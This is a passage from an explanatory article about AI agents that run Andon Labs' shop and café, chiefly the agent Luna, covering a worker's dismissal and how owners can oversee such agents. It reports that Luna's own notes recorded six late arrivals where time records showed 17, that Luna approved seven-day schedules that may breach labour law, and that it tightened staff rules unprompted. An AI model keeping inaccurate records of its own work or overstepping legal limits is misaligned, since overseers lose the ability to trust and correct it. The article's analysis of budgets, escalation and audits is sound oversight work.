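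Whether this was a first also depends on what counts as an AI boss. The Uber drivers who sued in Amsterdam may have lost their work with less human involvement than the employee at Andon Market, but Uber's software, unlike the shop's agent, didn't have a name or write a handbook. California's law against firing by software alone wouldn't have affected the July 2026 dismissal, because it takes effect a year later.

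### Decisions that nobody sees

People examined the dismissal more closely than any other part of Luna's work. They had let Luna decide almost entirely on its own to excuse the 17 late arrivals that led up to the dismissal.

When a program recommends a rent, somebody can accept or refuse the recommendation. A standing agent, which keeps running and responds to events, also makes decisions by not intervening. None of the 17 excuses would have alarmed a reviewer on its own. If someone at Andon Labs had approved Luna's messages one by one, the reply about the quiet hour would probably have seemed polite. The error was visible only to someone who read the messages together, and nobody had that job.

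Reviewing every decision would also be expensive. If Luna makes 40 decisions a day and each takes three minutes to check, the checking takes two hours. The owner of a single shop might accept that, but 20 such shops would need 40 hours of checking a day, the work of five full-time employees. Their wages would use up much of the saving from using agents.

Luna was stricter about some single incidents than about weeks of lateness. Claw Times, citing NBC News, reports that after seeing a worker use a phone during a slow hour, Luna tightened the handbook's rules on phones. Petersson said this felt "dystopian". When the employee who had been coming in late messaged during a shift that they were leaving the shop, Luna told them to stay, or to turn around if they had already left. With so few incidents, the difference may be a coincidence, but a system with poor memory would tend to react to single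 events and miss patterns.

### Limits, escalation and audits

A company can't check every decision of a standing agent, so it has to set limits on the agent's work and check the accumulated results instead. Four kinds of control are common, and Andon Market has tested each of them to some extent.

A budget limits how much an agent can lose. Luna's $100,000 did this for the shop as a whole, but a company would normally want smaller limits as well. It needs a weekly or monthly cap in addition to a cap on single orders, because an agent limited to $500 per order can still spend $15,000 a week by placing 30 orders. Neither cap is likely to stop an order for 1,000 toilet covers, which are cheap, but a rule that holds any order for more than three months' supply would. Budgets also do little to protect employees, since misleading them in a job interview costs the shop nothing.

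Permissions determine which actions the agent can take, and they matter most for actions the company can't easily undo. Andon Labs can return surplus candles, but it can't undo a week of missed wages as easily, and it kept control of both pay and dismissals. It was less careful with schedules. TechFeed reports that Luna approved seven-day working weeks, which in California can entitle a worker to extra pay. Andon Labs would be liable as the employer. Scheduling software that blocks a seventh day would prevent such schedules whether or not Luna took the law into account.

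The company also has to decide what its staff may do when the agent fails. Two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could have completed the sale, but nobody had authorized them to take cash or cards. The mugs arrived broken after about two weeks of emails and payment links that didn't work.

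Escalation rules define when an agent must stop and refer a matter to a person. Luna did this with the broken checkout tool, which it recognized as a problem, but it didn't recognize the lateness as one. Requiring an agent to ask for help when it is unsure can miss problems like this, because the agent may be confident when it is wrong or may not have considered the question at all. A trigger outside the agent is safer. A time clock that alerts a person after the third late arrival in 30 days would have enforced Luna's handbook without any AI. If the lateness was spread evenly, the alert would have come at about the fourth shift.

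In the search for a replacement, a fixed rule prevented a hire that the agent had recommended twice. According to TechFeed, Luna recommended a candidate whose application had several warning signs, and so did the models in all 21 replays. When Andon Labs reminded the models of what had gone wrong with the previous employee, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna couldn't reach any of the references, but it gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs then made one successful reference check a condition of the job. The candidate couldn't meet it and wasn't hired. The shop may have lost a good employee, since references can be unreachable for innocent reasons, but the rule didn't depend on how favorably a model read a résumé.

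An auditor who relied on Luna's own notes would have found six late arrivals, while the time records showed 17. Audits need records that the agent doesn't write, such as bank statements, time-clock records and messages from suppliers. Random checks are useful for finding common mistakes. If 1% of an agent's decisions are bad, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. But an auditor who drew one of Luna's decisions to excuse lateness would probably have passed it. To find mistakes made up of many individually acceptable decisions, she would also need totals, such as late arrivals per employee or refunds per customer.

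### Other businesses run by agents

Andon Labs has since put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". This made some purchasing mistakes visible, but it couldn't reveal problems with other decisions, such as leave approvals. According to TechFeed, Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received between them.

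Both businesses belong to the same company, so they can't show how agents would do under an ordinary owner. That may change, because Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it was opening up its platform, according to Slashdot. Petersson expects AI to eventually run some companies completely and employ people to do the physical work. At Andon Market, researchers were reading Luna's logs to learn how it would behave, and even they let one employee arrive late 17 times. An owner who used the platform to save a manager's salary would have less time to read the logs and less reason to publish them.
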